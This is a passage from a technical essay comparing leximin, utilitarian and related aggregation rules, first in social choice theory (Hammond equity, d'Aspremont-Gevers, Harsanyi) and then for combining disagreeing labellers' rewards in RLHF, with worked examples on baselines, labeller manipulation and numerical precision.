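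Their proof shows that whenever leximin ranks one vector above another, we can get from the lower to the higher in a finite number of steps. Each step swaps members' utilities, raises one member's utility, or makes a change that Hammond equity justifies. For example, we can get from A = (1, 10, 10) to B = (4, 5, 6) in two steps. First, raising the first member from 1 to 2 and lowering the second from 10 to 5 gives (2, 5, 10). Then raising the first from 2 to 4 and lowering the third from 10 to 6 gives B. Hammond equity justifies both steps, although the total falls from 21 to 17 and then to 15.

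This also explains how an axiom about two people can give one person priority over a million. In the earlier example, raising one person from 1 to 1.01 was better under leximin even if a million others fell from 1,000 to 1.02. We can divide her gain into a million equal parts, each a hundred-millionth of a unit, and pair each part with one other person's loss. Every step is acceptable under Hammond equity. People who find the axiom attractive are probably imagining larger gains. We could prevent this by limiting the axiom to gains above some minimum size, but the size of a gain is meaningless if only levels are comparable.

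Gravel and colleagues show that without strong Pareto, anonymity and Hammond equity favour one vector over another only when leximin agrees with a rule they call antileximax. This rule prefers the vector whose best-off member has less, and breaks ties by comparing the second best-off, and so on. Both rules put B first among A, B and C, but leximin ranks C above A and antileximax ranks A above C. Adding strong Pareto settles this pair in favour of C. Raising A's third member from 10 to 12 is an improvement by strong Pareto, and Hammond equity then supports moving the other two from 1 and 10 to 4 and 4, which gives C.

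The theorem is convincing only if Hammond equity is. Gravel and colleagues defend Hammond equity as the natural replacement for Pigou-Dalton when only levels are comparable, because we then cannot say that one person gained exactly as much as another lost. They concede that using it when we have more information means taking a somewhat extreme view of inequality. That seems right, because if we know that one person gains 1 and another loses 97, we need a reason to ignore the difference in size.

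### The sum from gains, leximin from levels

In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) derived leximin and the utilitarian sum from nearly the same axioms. If utility gains can be compared between people but utility levels cannot, the sum is the only ranking that satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto. They adapted the proof from John Milnor's work on decisions under uncertainty.

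The proof repeatedly sorts and subtracts. For example, (1, 10, 10) and (4, 5, 12) both total 21 and are already in ascending order. Subtracting the smaller entry in each position (1, 5 and 10) from both vectors gives (0, 5, 0) and (3, 0, 2). This changes each member's zero by the same amount under both options, so it cannot affect the ranking. Sorting again, which anonymity allows, gives (0, 0, 5) and (0, 2, 3). Subtracting again gives (0, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 0), which are equally good by anonymity, so the original vectors are equally good too.

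The same steps show that any two vectors with equal totals are equally good. If the totals differ, adding strong Pareto makes the vector with the larger total better. For example, (1, 10, 11) is better than (1, 10, 10) by strong Pareto, and (1, 10, 10) is as good as (4, 5, 12) because their totals are equal, so (1, 10, 11) is better than (4, 5, 12).

This result supports the sum less than it appears to. If we can freely shift the zero point of each person's utility scale, we cannot say who is worse off, so no rule can give priority to the worse-off. d'Aspremont and Gevers themselves say that this lack of concern for distribution is built into the assumption about comparability. An egalitarian who thinks we can often tell who is worse off has no reason to accept that assumption.

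Suppose instead that levels are comparable but gains are not, and that there are at least three members. Then only leximin and leximax satisfy anonymity, strong Pareto and separability. Leximax compares the best-off members first, then the second best-off, and so on. Among A, B and C, it ranks C first and B last.

A conflict between two members shows why. Under one option they have 1 and 100, and under the other 2 and 3. A second conflict is the same except that it has 4 in place of 100. The numbers have the same order in both cases, since 1 < 2 < 3 < 100 and 1 < 2 < 3 < 4, so a rule that uses only levels must rank the options the same way in both. Separability extends this to larger groups in which the choice affects no one else. The rule must therefore always favor the worse-off member, always favor the better-off member, or always be indifferent.

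Strong Pareto rules out indifference, because if (2, 3) and (1.5, 3) were both as good as (1, 100), they would be as good as each other, even though (2, 3) is better for one member and worse for nobody. Always favoring the worse-off is Hammond equity, which leads to leximin. Always favoring the better-off leads to leximax, which d'Aspremont and Gevers exclude with a minimal equity axiom that requires only that the ranking not be leximax.

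Separability is essential here. Without it, a rule could compare the median utility first and use the other positions only to break ties. Such a rule ranks (3, 4, 0) above (1, 9, 0), but reverses the ranking if the third member has 10 instead of 0 under both options.

As d'Aspremont and Gevers point out, the sum also satisfies separability and minimal equity, so their lists of axioms for the sum and leximin differ only in what they assume to be comparable. They doubt that comparing levels is less demanding than comparing gains, and think that once we compare people at all, the natural assumption is that we can do both. Finding out which comparisons are possible may therefore not tell us which rule to choose.

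They left open which rules would then remain. Robert Deschamps and Gevers answered this in 1978, in a theorem that Blackorby and colleagues report. Suppose a rule satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and minimal equity, and its ranking stays the same when the zero and unit of everyone's utility scale change in the same way. With at least three members, the rule must either be leximin or rank by total utility whenever totals differ.

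Eric Maskin's theorem from the same year shows that adding continuity leaves only the sum. Continuity, separability, anonymity and strong Pareto together imply that the rule adds up some transformed utility g(u). Among such rules, only the sum and the exponential forms always keep the same ranking when the same constant is added to everyone's utility, and the exponential forms can change the ranking when everyone's utility is multiplied by the same positive constant.

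A compromise between the sum and leximin therefore requires either defending a meaningful zero or unit, which allows a power mean or soft-min, or weakening separability. Rank-weighted sums weaken separability, but they are continuous, and common changes of zero and unit don't affect their rankings. Defending a zero seems the more promising option for well-being, since "neutral" has a fairly clear meaning for a life.

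If both utility levels and utility gains are comparable across people, the available information permits both leximin and the sum, so the choice between them depends on ethical axioms. The sum's counterpart to Hammond equity is what Blackorby and colleagues call incremental equity, the axiom that an extra unit of utility is equally good whoever receives it. Incremental equity and a weak Pareto condition are enough to imply the sum. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) remark that the force of incremental equity is not self-evident. The same is true of Hammond equity, and each axiom comes close to stating the view it is supposed to support.

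### Harsanyi's theorem and the ranking of risks

John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 starts from rationality under risk. It assumes that each person ranks lotteries over outcomes by expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, and that society also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some social number. It also assumes that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. Harsanyi proved that the social number must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. The weights need not be equal, but anonymity makes them equal in the version that Blackorby and colleagues prove.

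A coin toss shows why. Let W(u) be the social value of a utility vector u, and toss a fair coin between u and v. Each person cares only about expected utility, so everyone is indifferent between the toss and a certain outcome with the vector (u + v)/2. By the third premise, society is indifferent too. But by the second premise, the social value of the toss is the average of W(u) and W(v). Therefore

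W((u + v)/2) = (W(u) + W(v))/2.

If this holds for all u and v, an extra unit for a given member must add the same amount to W no matter how much she and the others already have.

The minimum fails this test. Suppose an indivisible good is worth 10 to whichever of two people gets it, so the outcomes are (10, 0) and (0, 10). Each outcome has a minimum of 0, so the average of the minimums is 0, but the average of the outcomes is (5, 5), which has a minimum of 5. Leximin over expected utilities fails for a similar reason. It ranks the two outcomes equally but ranks a fair coin toss between them above both, because the toss gives each person an expected utility of 5. Under the second premise, a toss between two equally good outcomes can be no better than either.

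The second premise, which applies expected-utility reasoning to society as a whole, is therefore the one that excludes leximin. The economist Peter Diamond rejected it in 1967, and Sen later did too. They argued that a society which ranks lotteries in this way cannot consider whether a procedure is fair. When only one of two people can have a good, most people would probably say that tossing a coin for it is better than handing it to one of them, because the toss gives both a chance, even though someone ends up with nothing either way.

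This reply leads to a problem once the coin has fallen. The outcome is then (10, 0), which leximin ranks below another toss, so leximin seems to recommend tossing again after every toss. A defender can sensibly answer that the loser has already had her chance, but this makes the ranking depend on how an outcome came about, which the utility vector does not record.

An egalitarian could instead keep the second premise and give up the third, by taking the minimum in each outcome and then averaging these minimums. The toss then has a value of 0 and a certain (4, 4) has a value of 4, so society would choose (4, 4), although both people expect 5 from the toss and prefer it. Blackorby and colleagues describe this as letting social rationality override individual rationality. Diamond's reply seems better, because it is hard to justify to people why equality should overrule a preference they all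 share.

Harsanyi's theorem adds up the utilities that describe people's choices under risk, and Blackorby and colleagues note that treating these as measures of well-being requires a further assumption. Suppose everyone's choices maximise the expected square root of well-being. The sum of those square roots ranks outcomes without risk exactly as the power mean of well-being with p = 1/2 does. Greater aversion to risk would correspond to a lower p. The theorem therefore supports adding up these utilities, but it supports adding up well-being only if people are neutral about risks to their own well-being.

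*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify using the population's average utility as the target when a language model learns from people who disagree. This justification depends on the theorem's premises and on whether different people's learned rewards are comparable.

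## Combining several people's rewards into one training reward

People who judge a language model's responses often disagree, and RLHF has to turn their judgements into one reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the usual steps. Developers first train a model on examples of good responses. The model then generates pairs of responses to the same prompt, and people choose the one they prefer. Next, developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each response y a reward r(y) that fits these choices. The standard assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that a person prefers response y to response z with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(z) − r(y))). If the rewards are equal, people prefer each response half the time, and if one reward is a unit higher, they prefer that response 73 per cent of the time. Finally, developers train the language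 model to maximise expected reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar text.

### A single reward model already aggregates

The usual practice is to pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward to all of them. The fitting procedure then determines how disagreements are resolved, even though nobody has chosen an aggregation rule.

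*Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two one-sided responses and a compromise. Half the people value the first response at 1, the second at 0 and the compromise at slightly less than 1, say 0.9. The other half value the first at 0, the second at 1 and the compromise at 0.9. If people always pick the response they prefer, every pair splits evenly, so all three responses get the same fitted reward. Choosing among them at random gives each person 0.63 on average, while the compromise would give everyone 0.9. The comparisons would be the same if the compromise were worth only 0.1.

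In practice, comparisons carry some information about strength of preference, because people make more mistakes when two responses are close in value. If people answer as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the compromise wins 59 per cent of its comparisons with either rival.

But the pooled reward can still favour a response that lowers average utility. Aouad and colleagues describe a population in which 70 per cent of people gain 1 from a new response and the other 30 per cent lose some larger amount. The first group picks the new response 73 per cent of the time, so the response wins at least 51 per cent of all comparisons, however much the others dislike it. If the others lose 10 each, the pooled reward favours the new response even though it lowers average utility by 2.3.

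Aouad and colleagues show that, when the differences between responses are normally distributed, the pooled fit is a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average variance of their answers, so people with stronger preferences get less weight. On a given pair, someone who is equally likely to pick either response has a variance of 0.25, and someone who picks the same one 99 per cent of the time has a variance of about 0.01.

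The pooled reward is thus neither utilitarian nor leximin. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that it amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a response one point for every response a voter ranks below it. Rawat also reports a theorem by Luise Ge and colleagues that, when rewards must be a linear function of a response's features, the fitted reward can rank one response above another that everyone prefers.

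Aouad and colleagues propose a correction meant to rank responses by average utility. It fits the reward only to the majority choice in each pair of responses, and it recovers the right ranking if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. The utilities in their own example are not symmetric, so the correction makes the same mistake there as the pooled fit.

### Estimating, combining and optimising

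Park and colleagues make the aggregation rule explicit. Their method estimates a separate reward for each person, so it requires a record of who made each comparison.

They assume that everyone's reward depends on the same few features of a response, but that each person weights them differently. They estimate the features and weights together by finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. Everyone's comparisons help identify the features, but a person's weights depend mainly on that person's own comparisons. The upper bound on the error therefore shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons per person, and recruiting more people can't replace asking each person more questions.

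The next step is to apply the soft-min to the estimated rewards for each response, which gives one combined reward per response. The last step is to find the policy with the highest expected combined reward, where a policy is a rule that gives each possible response a probability.

Because the reward estimates may be wrong, Park and colleagues consider all the reward functions that fit the data about as well as the best estimate. They choose the policy that does best, relative to a reference policy, under the least favourable of these functions. This adds a second minimum, taken over possible estimates rather than over people, which applies even at α = 0, where the combined reward is the plain average.

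At α = −∞, which Park and colleagues describe as leximin-based, the combined reward is the minimum. Leaving aside the precaution, an implementation would maximise

E[min(r₁(y), …, rₙ(y))],

the expected value of the lowest reward, where y is a response drawn from the policy. If two responses have utility vectors B = (4, 5, 6) and C = (4, 4, 12), both get a reward of 4. Training then has no reason to favour B, and under the usual penalty the two keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model.

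Soft-min with a finite α ranks B above C once α is negative enough, but the ranking may hardly affect the trained model. In Rawat's formula for the best policy under the penalty, each response's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. At α = −10, the soft-min of B is about 0.07 higher than that of C. With λ = 0.5, this raises the odds of B relative to C by only 15 per cent. As α falls further, the gap and its effect shrink towards zero. With a fixed penalty, the trained policies therefore approach the maximin policy, although the rankings approach leximin.

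The axioms that Park and colleagues use to justify the soft-min do not support the label either, because they include continuity, which leximin violates, and separability, which the minimum violates.

### Taking the minimum before or after averaging

A policy usually produces different responses on different occasions, so the rewards have to be combined over occasions as well as over people. Suppose two people value three possible responses at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4).

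| Policy | Expected rewards | Average of the minimums | Minimum of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first response | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between the first two | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always the third response | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If we take the minimum for each response and then average over responses, the best policy always gives the third response, but if we average each person's reward first and then take the minimum, the best policy is the coin flip. Kim and colleagues call the first objective "expected scalarised returns" and the second "scalarised expected returns", where "scalarised" means reduced to a single number. They recommend the first when the outcome of a single run matters most, and the second when the policy runs many times and the rewards accumulate. Park and colleagues use expected scalarised returns.

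The order matters for the soft-min but not for the plain average. Applied to each response separately, the soft-min favours the one-sided responses when α is above about −0.82 and the compromise when α is below that. Applied to expected rewards, it favours the coin flip at every negative α.

Peter Diamond argued that a coin toss is fairer because it gives both people a chance, which supports the second objective. The average of the minimums does not reflect that chance, because somebody gets 0 however the coin lands.

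Diamond's argument is stronger for a model that answers many prompts than for a single coin toss. Suppose every answer gives a reward of 9 to one person and 1 to the other. The average of the minimums is 1 whether the same person loses every time or the two take turns. The minimum of the averages is 1 in the first case and 5 in the second. This distinction seems right if the rewards add up over time, but it is less convincing when they do not, because a good answer about a recipe can't make up for a dangerous one about medication.

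The first objective is also easier to use in standard RLHF, because it only changes the reward given to each complete response. The second cannot be reduced to a fixed reward per response. Under any such reward, a coin flip between the first two responses is optimal only if their rewards are equal, and then always giving the first is also optimal. Training on the second objective therefore has to keep increasing the weight of whoever is currently worse off.

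In the first version of their paper, Zhong and colleagues take the lowest reward that any person gets on each prompt, measured from a baseline, and average it over prompts. They call this objective leximin. In a later version, they maximise the lowest of the parties' expected rewards and call the rule egalitarian. "Egalitarian" is the more accurate name, since neither version breaks ties by the second-lowest reward, as leximin requires.

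### What dropping the log changes

Park and colleagues also give a version of the soft-min without the log,

(1/α) × {[exp(αr₁) + … + exp(αrₙ)]/n − 1},

and state that both versions lead to the same optimal policy because the log is an increasing function. This is true if we are ranking single responses. It is also true of whole policies if every response has a certain outcome, the rewards are known, there is no penalty, and the policy can pick the best response to each prompt separately. Otherwise the two versions can disagree, because the average of a transformed number is not in general the transform of the average.

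The versions with and without the log can rank responses differently even when everyone has the same rewards. Suppose one response gives everyone a reward of 1, and another gives everyone 0 or everyone 3 with equal probability, perhaps because the result depends on what the user writes next. With the log, the combined reward equals the shared reward, so the second response has the higher expected value, 1.5 compared with 1. Without the log, at α = −1, a shared reward of r becomes 1 − exp(−r), so the first response has the higher expected value, 0.63 compared with 0.48.

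The penalty for leaving the starting model has a similar effect. Suppose two responses are equally likely at the start, and one gives everyone a reward of 1 while the other gives everyone 2. With λ = 0.5, training on the version with the log gives the better response a probability of 88 per cent. Without the log, the two rewards are closer together, so the probability is only 61 per cent.

The version without the log is utilitarian aggregation of a utility that rises more and more slowly with reward, because its expected value is the average over people of each person's expected transformed reward. But as α goes to minus infinity, its values go to zero rather than to the minimum for every response that gives everyone a positive reward, so the training signal disappears.

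### Who counts as worst-off

To find the worst-off person, we need to compare reward levels between people, but pairwise choices do not reveal levels. The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference r(y) − r(z), so adding 100 to all of one person's rewards leaves every predicted choice the same. We therefore cannot rule out such a shift with any number of comparisons.

The unknown constant can vary from one prompt to another. Rawat shows this with a choice between keeping and replacing an engine. The true rewards are 1 and −0.5 at low mileage, and 0.2 and −0.5 at high mileage. A standard method of learning from preferences recovers 0.24 and −1.26 at low mileage, and 0.30 and −0.40 at high mileage. The differences of 1.5 and 0.7 are correct, but both recovered rewards are 0.76 too low at low mileage and 0.10 too high at high mileage.

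These constants can change how the minimum and leximin rank the responses to a prompt, but not how the sum ranks them. Suppose two people compare responses D, E and F. The first person's choices show that D is 5 units better than F and that E is 3 units better than F. The second person's choices show that D is 1 unit better than F and that E is 2 units better than F. To get levels from these differences, we have to choose each person's zero.

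| Baseline for each person | D | E | F | Highest sum | Highest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F is 0 | (5, 1) | (3, 2) | (0, 0) | D | E |
| Favourite response is 0 | (0, −1) | (−2, 0) | (−5, −2) | D | D |
| Average of the three is 0 | (2.33, 0) | (0.33, 1) | (−2.67, −1) | D | E |
| Least-liked is 0, favourite is 1 | (1, 0.5) | (0.6, 1) | (0, 0) | E | E |

All four rows fit the same preferences. If F is the model's current response, the first row measures what each person gains from a change, and the second person gains least under both D and E. The second row measures how far each person is from their favourite response, and under E the first person is furthest away. Both seem reasonable ways to define the worst-off, but they lead to different choices. Leximin gives the same result as the minimum in every row because the lowest values never tie.

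The last row also changes the unit of each person's rewards, which changes the sum's choice too. The Bradley-Terry model defines this unit by how consistently a person answers, so a difference of 1 always means choosing the better response 73 per cent of the time. Someone who answers carefully will therefore seem to have stronger preferences than someone who cares just as much but answers in a hurry. This means the sum also has a comparability problem, although a smaller one.

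Park and colleagues subtract the expected combined reward of a reference policy. This removes a constant that is the same for everyone, but not constants that differ between people. One of their theorems is that pooling probabilities matches combining rewards when labellers give probabilities instead of choosing one response. They assume that all labellers' rewards share a lower bound, but this is too weak to guarantee the match. If two people's rewards for two answers are (0, 1) and (0, 3), both have a lower bound of 0. At α = −∞, combining the rewards gives the second answer a probability of 73 per cent, while pooling the probabilities gives it 94 per cent. The two methods match if each person's exponentiated rewards add up to the same total, and requiring this is itself a choice of baseline.

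In their first version, Zhong and colleagues explicitly set each person's baseline to the reward of the response that person likes least. They mention the reward under a reference policy as an alternative. Their choice requires data that are informative about the least-liked responses as well as the best ones. They point out that the sum avoids this requirement because it needs no baseline.

The least-liked response is also a fragile baseline because a language model can produce almost any text. Suppose we add a response G that the first person rates the same as F and the second rates 10 units below F. Measured from the new baselines, D is worth (5, 11) and E is worth (3, 12). Maximising the minimum now selects D instead of E, although nobody would want the model to give G.

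### False reports and payments

A rule that gives priority to the worst-off gives people a reason to seem worse off than they are. In the example above, with each person's favourite set to zero, maximizing the minimum selects D, because the lowest reward is −1 under D and −2 under E. If the second person claims that D is 3 units worse than E instead of 1, the lowest reward under D becomes −3, and the rule selects E, which that person prefers.

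Park and colleagues show the same problem with probabilities. One labeller gives two answers the probabilities (0.6, 0.4), and all the others give (0.2, 0.8). The minimum rule takes the lowest probability for each answer, here 0.2 and 0.4, and rescales them to add up to 1. The result is (1/3, 2/3). If the first labeller instead reports (13/15, 2/15), the lowest probabilities are 0.2 and 2/15, and the result is (0.6, 0.4), which is that labeller's true opinion.

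However many other labellers there are, one person can always lower the lowest probability reported for an answer. By reporting 1 per cent for the second answer, this labeller could raise the first to 95 per cent. But one false report can move a plain average of 100 labellers by at most one percentage point.

They propose charging labellers for their effect on others, as in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from auction theory. The pooled result is the one with the smallest total distance from everyone's reported opinions. Each labeller then pays the amount by which their report increases the others' total distance from the pooled result, compared with leaving that report out.

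For example, suppose two labellers have true opinions (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8), and α = −1. The distance of a result (q₁, q₂) from an opinion (p₁, p₂) is, up to a constant, half of q₁²/p₁ + q₂²/p₂ − 1. Honest reports give the result (0.36, 0.64). The first labeller's distance from this result is 0.12 and the charge is 0.08, for a total loss of 0.20. This labeller could move the result to (0.6, 0.4) by reporting about 87 per cent for the first answer, which would reduce the distance to zero but raise the charge to 0.50. Honest reporting gives a lower total loss, and Park and colleagues prove that it is always at least as good as lying, whatever the others report.

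The proof assumes that labellers care only about the distance between their own opinion and the result, that they all measure this distance with the formula that matches the chosen α, and that a unit of distance is worth the same amount of money to everyone. The last assumption raises the problem of comparing people again, this time in terms of money. The distance is defined only for finite α, so the guarantee does not cover the minimum rule in the original example.

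Someone must also be able to charge the labellers. Park and colleagues suggest a government that taxes them or a company that adjusts their pay. This may be realistic for contractors, but it is hard to imagine for ordinary users who click on the response they prefer. Rawat reports that research has found training rules that make honesty the best strategy without payments, but that these rules sacrifice some quality in the final policy.

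### Rules that avoid the minimum

Zhong and colleagues mainly use the Nash rule, which multiplies together each person's gain over their baseline. With F as the baseline, the products are 5 × 1 = 5 for D and 3 × 2 = 6 for E, so E wins. Like the geometric mean, which ranks options the same way, the rule needs no common unit. It needs no common zero either, because adding a constant to one person's rewards raises that person's baseline by the same amount. The Nash rule therefore suits learned rewards better than the sum or the minimum does.

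The choice still depends on which response serves as the baseline. After we add G, the products are 55 for D and 36 for E, so the choice changes just as it did under the minimum. The later version of the paper points out that a constant can cancel out of people's comparisons and still affect which policy is best.

Zhong and colleagues also propose a rule that uses no rewards. For each pair of responses, it averages the margins by which each person prefers one to the other. It then selects a von Neumann winner, a possibly randomized policy that no other policy beats on this average. If three responses each beat the next in a circle by the same margin, the winner gives each a probability of one third. Because the rule ignores reward levels, it needs no baseline, but it also cannot give priority to the worst-off.

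A von Neumann winner can also ignore large minorities. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example in which slightly more than half the people prefer one of two responses. The von Neumann winner always gives that response, as does standard RLHF without the penalty, so a tiny shift in opinion can reverse the policy completely.

Their alternative, population-proportional alignment, gives each response a probability that reflects the share of people who like it best. Picking a person at random and giving their favourite response would do this perfectly, but it requires knowing people's first choices. Pairwise comparisons do not reveal the exact shares of first choices, but they do set upper limits on them. If 30 per cent of people prefer one response to some rival, at most 30 per cent can like it best. The method finds the lowest limit for each response and makes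 the probabilities proportional to these limits. With two responses and a split of 51 to 49, the probabilities are 51 and 49 per cent.

This method requires no record of who made which comparison, unlike the methods of Park and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues. It also limits manipulation without payments. A group that makes up a share w of the population cannot raise the probability of its favourite above (1 + w)/2 by giving false answers. For a group of 10 per cent, the limit is 55 per cent. This is loose, but much safer than the minimum rule, under which a single labeller could raise the probability to 95 per cent.

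Proportionality and priority for the worst-off are different ideas of fairness. Proportionality gives a group of 1 per cent about 1 per cent of the influence, while a minimum over groups gives it the same priority as a group of 99 per cent. Proportionality also considers only first choices, as Kim, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. In the example with a compromise worth 0.9 to everyone, nobody likes the compromise best, so perfect proportionality would never choose it and would give each person 0.5 on average. The method based on upper limits chooses each response a third of the time, for an average of 0.63. The sum, the Nash rule and leximin would all choose the compromise, provided that the learned rewards reflect how much people value it.

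## Choosing a finite parameter and computing leximin directly

The ranking of a power mean or soft-min approaches leximin only as its parameter goes to minus infinity, but we have to pick a finite value to use either one. How negative that value must be depends on whether we want to protect the worst-off member or get the whole leximin ranking. We can also compute the leximin optimum in stages, without the formula.

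### A parameter that protects the minimum

Suppose we want an option whose minimum utility is at least a fraction c of the highest achievable minimum. Kim and colleagues start their search at p₀ = −ln(n)/ln(1/c), which is negative enough to guarantee this. To see why, let u be the option with the highest power mean at p₀ and v the option with the highest minimum. The minimum of u is at least c times the power mean of u. The power mean of u is at least that of v, which is at least the minimum of v.

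| Members | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 | c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.3 | −22 | −229 |
| 100 | −6.6 | −44 | −458 |
| 10,000 | −13 | −87 | −916 |

These values cover the worst case, so a less extreme p is often enough. For the soft-min, α = −ln(n)/d brings the minimum within d of the best possible minimum. With 100 members and d = 0.5, α is about −9.2.

The rule protects the minimum, but it doesn't always rank options with equal minimums in leximin order. Suppose option A gives one member a utility of 4 and the other 99 a utility of 5, while option B gives one member 4, another 4.6, and each of the other 98 a utility of 100. Leximin ranks A higher because its second-lowest utility is 5, compared with 4.6 in B. The power mean ranks B higher at p = −44, and ranks A higher only once p falls below about −55.

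Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024) prove in *Lexicographic Optimization* that, for any set of options, the two lowest rewards of the option that maximizes the soft-min are at most about ln(n)/|α| below their leximin values. No such bound holds for the third-lowest reward or any higher one. In their example, the options are all the mixtures of (ε, ε, 1) and (0, 2/3, 2/3), where ε is a small positive number. Leximin selects (ε, ε, 1). With ε = 0.001 and α = −10, the soft-min selects roughly (0.00007, 0.62, 0.69), so the highest reward is 0.31 below its leximin value. However negative α is, a small enough ε produces a similar gap.

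Most people would probably prefer the soft-min's choice here, since one member loses less than 0.001 and another goes from almost nothing to 0.62. The choice is a failure only if the goal is to match leximin exactly.

### A few policies for every p

Someone who doesn't know which p to use can compare several policies. Kim and colleagues' algorithm builds a small set of policies, called a portfolio. For every p up to 1, the portfolio includes a policy that reaches at least a fraction c of the best possible power mean.

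The algorithm starts with the best policy at p₀, which is good for every lower p. A line search then finds how far above p₀ the same policy stays good, using a lower bound a that starts at the current p and an upper bound b that starts at 1. The search stops when the policy's value at a is at least c times the best possible value at b, and b becomes the next p. The policy is then good for every p between a and b, because a power mean never falls as p rises, so the policy's value in that range is at least its value at a, and the best possible value is at most the one at b.

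Otherwise the search tries the midpoint. If the policy's value at a is at least √c times the best possible value at the midpoint, the midpoint becomes the new a, and if not, it becomes the new b. The algorithm repeats the whole procedure from each new p until it reaches 1. The midpoints account for most of the computation, since each one requires finding the best policy for another value of p.

Every step except possibly the last raises the best possible value by a factor of at least 1/√c. If the largest possible reward is κ times the smallest, the total rise cannot exceed a factor of κ, so there are at most 1 + 2 ln(κ)/ln(1/c) steps. For κ = 10 and c = 0.9, that is at most 44 steps. The bound does not depend on the number of stakeholders, because the algorithm varies only one number. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) builds similar portfolios of language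 models for every weighted sum of several rewards. In that setting, each reward adds a weight to vary, and the bound on the portfolio's size grows exponentially with the number of rewards.

Kim and colleagues tested the portfolios over p in three domains. In a simulated grid, a taxi divides its time among four routes. In a simulated disaster, an agency divides aid among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods. The third domain uses data from ARMMAN, an Indian organisation that sends health messages to mothers and decides which of them also get a call from a health worker. The table shows, for each portfolio, what share of the best possible value it achieves at its worst p.

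| Domain | Policies | Portfolio algorithm | Random values of p | Cheaper heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Disaster aid | 4 | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.921 |
| Health calls | 2 | 0.982 | 0.941 | 0.938 |

The full algorithm solved 44, 43 and 7 optimisation problems for these portfolios. The heuristic solves only one per policy, but it has no guarantee. It starts with p₀ and 1, then repeatedly adds the midpoint of the interval that its current policies seem to cover worst.

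The guarantee of the full algorithm also depends on finding the best policy each time. A taxi portfolio of eight policies, built for c = 0.9, reached only 0.87, probably because of randomness in the training. In all three domains the algorithm chose from policies that Kim and colleagues had trained beforehand, so each problem took little compute to solve. Forty training runs of a large language model would take much more compute.

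A portfolio makes the choice of p easier to discuss, though it does not determine which p is right. For the health calls, c = 0.6 gives three policies, and staff can compare how each treats different age and education groups. At p = −∞, however, the algorithm compares only minimums, so a policy can count as good even if it treats the second worst-off member badly.

### What goes wrong at extreme values

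In single precision, a common number format in machine learning, positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ become zero. At p = −100, a utility of 4 contributes 4⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁶⁰, to the power mean. For the utility vector (4, 5, 6), all three terms become zero, and the calculation fails when it raises zero to a negative power.

The usual remedy for the soft-min is to take out the lowest reward m first:

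S_α(r) = m + (1/α) × ln{[exp(α(r₁ − m)) + … + exp(α(rₙ − m))]/n}.

The largest term is now exactly 1, but rounding can still erase the other terms. (For the power mean, we divide every utility by the lowest one.) Double precision keeps about 16 digits, so adding a number much smaller than 10⁻¹⁶ to 1 gives 1. At α = −40, a member one unit above the lowest contributes exp(−40), about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The computed soft-mins of (4, 5, 6) and (4, 50, 60) are therefore identical. Lowering α brings the ranking closer to leximin in exact arithmetic, but on a computer it eventually produces maximin.

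The range of usable α values can be narrow. Suppose two options have the same lowest reward, their second-lowest rewards differ by g, and the smaller of those two is D above the lowest. Leximin order is guaranteed once |α| exceeds the pairwise threshold, ln(n − 1)/g. In double precision, the smaller second-lowest reward affects the result only while |α| × D is below about 37. With n = 100 members, some α meets both conditions only if D is less than about eight times g.

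Training runs into trouble much earlier. Suppose three members have rewards of 1, 2 and 10. At α = −1, raising the middle member's reward from 2 to 10 adds 0.31 to the soft-min. At α = −10, the middle member's share of the gradient is about 0.005 per cent, and any gain to that member, however large, adds less than 0.000005 to the soft-min.

This does little harm while training can still raise the worst-off member's reward, because the next-worst-off member gains weight once she has nearly caught up with him. But if nothing can raise her reward above 1, leximin gives him priority next, while the soft-min still gives him almost no weight. An error of 0.00001 in her measured reward then outweighs any improvement training could make to his.

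A larger |α| also requires more accurate optimisation. Abernethy and colleagues prove that the best soft-min options approach the leximin optimum on a wide class of sets. Their theorem covers an imperfect optimiser only if its error in the sum of exponentials is below exp(−|α|R), where R is the largest absolute reward. For R = 10 and α = −10, this is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The gradient can also change more abruptly as |α| grows. For one standard algorithm, their bound on the steps needed for a given accuracy rises roughly in proportion to |α|.

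Developers of language models have used much milder values. *C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains models to modify drug molecules so that some chemical properties improve while others stay the same. One version combines the scores for these properties using a soft-min with α = −1, up to a constant. This version standardises each score within a group of four responses, so two scores can differ by at most about 3.5, and no property gets more than about 32 times the weight of another.

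Montero and colleagues, whose parameter k is −α, offer a rule of thumb for estimating the scale of k early in training. They choose the k at which the variance penalty, (k/2)σ², is on average as large as the lowest score's distance from zero. This gave about 4.4 in their runs, although the schedule they selected for medical questions stops at 2. They have not validated the rule separately.

### Raising the minimum in rounds

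If there is a short list of options with known utilities, we can simply sort each vector and compare them position by position. The harder case is a set with too many options to list, such as all the ways to divide a budget. A common method for such sets works in rounds:

1. Find the highest level that all the remaining members can reach together.
2. Find the members who cannot go above this level unless someone else falls below theirs.
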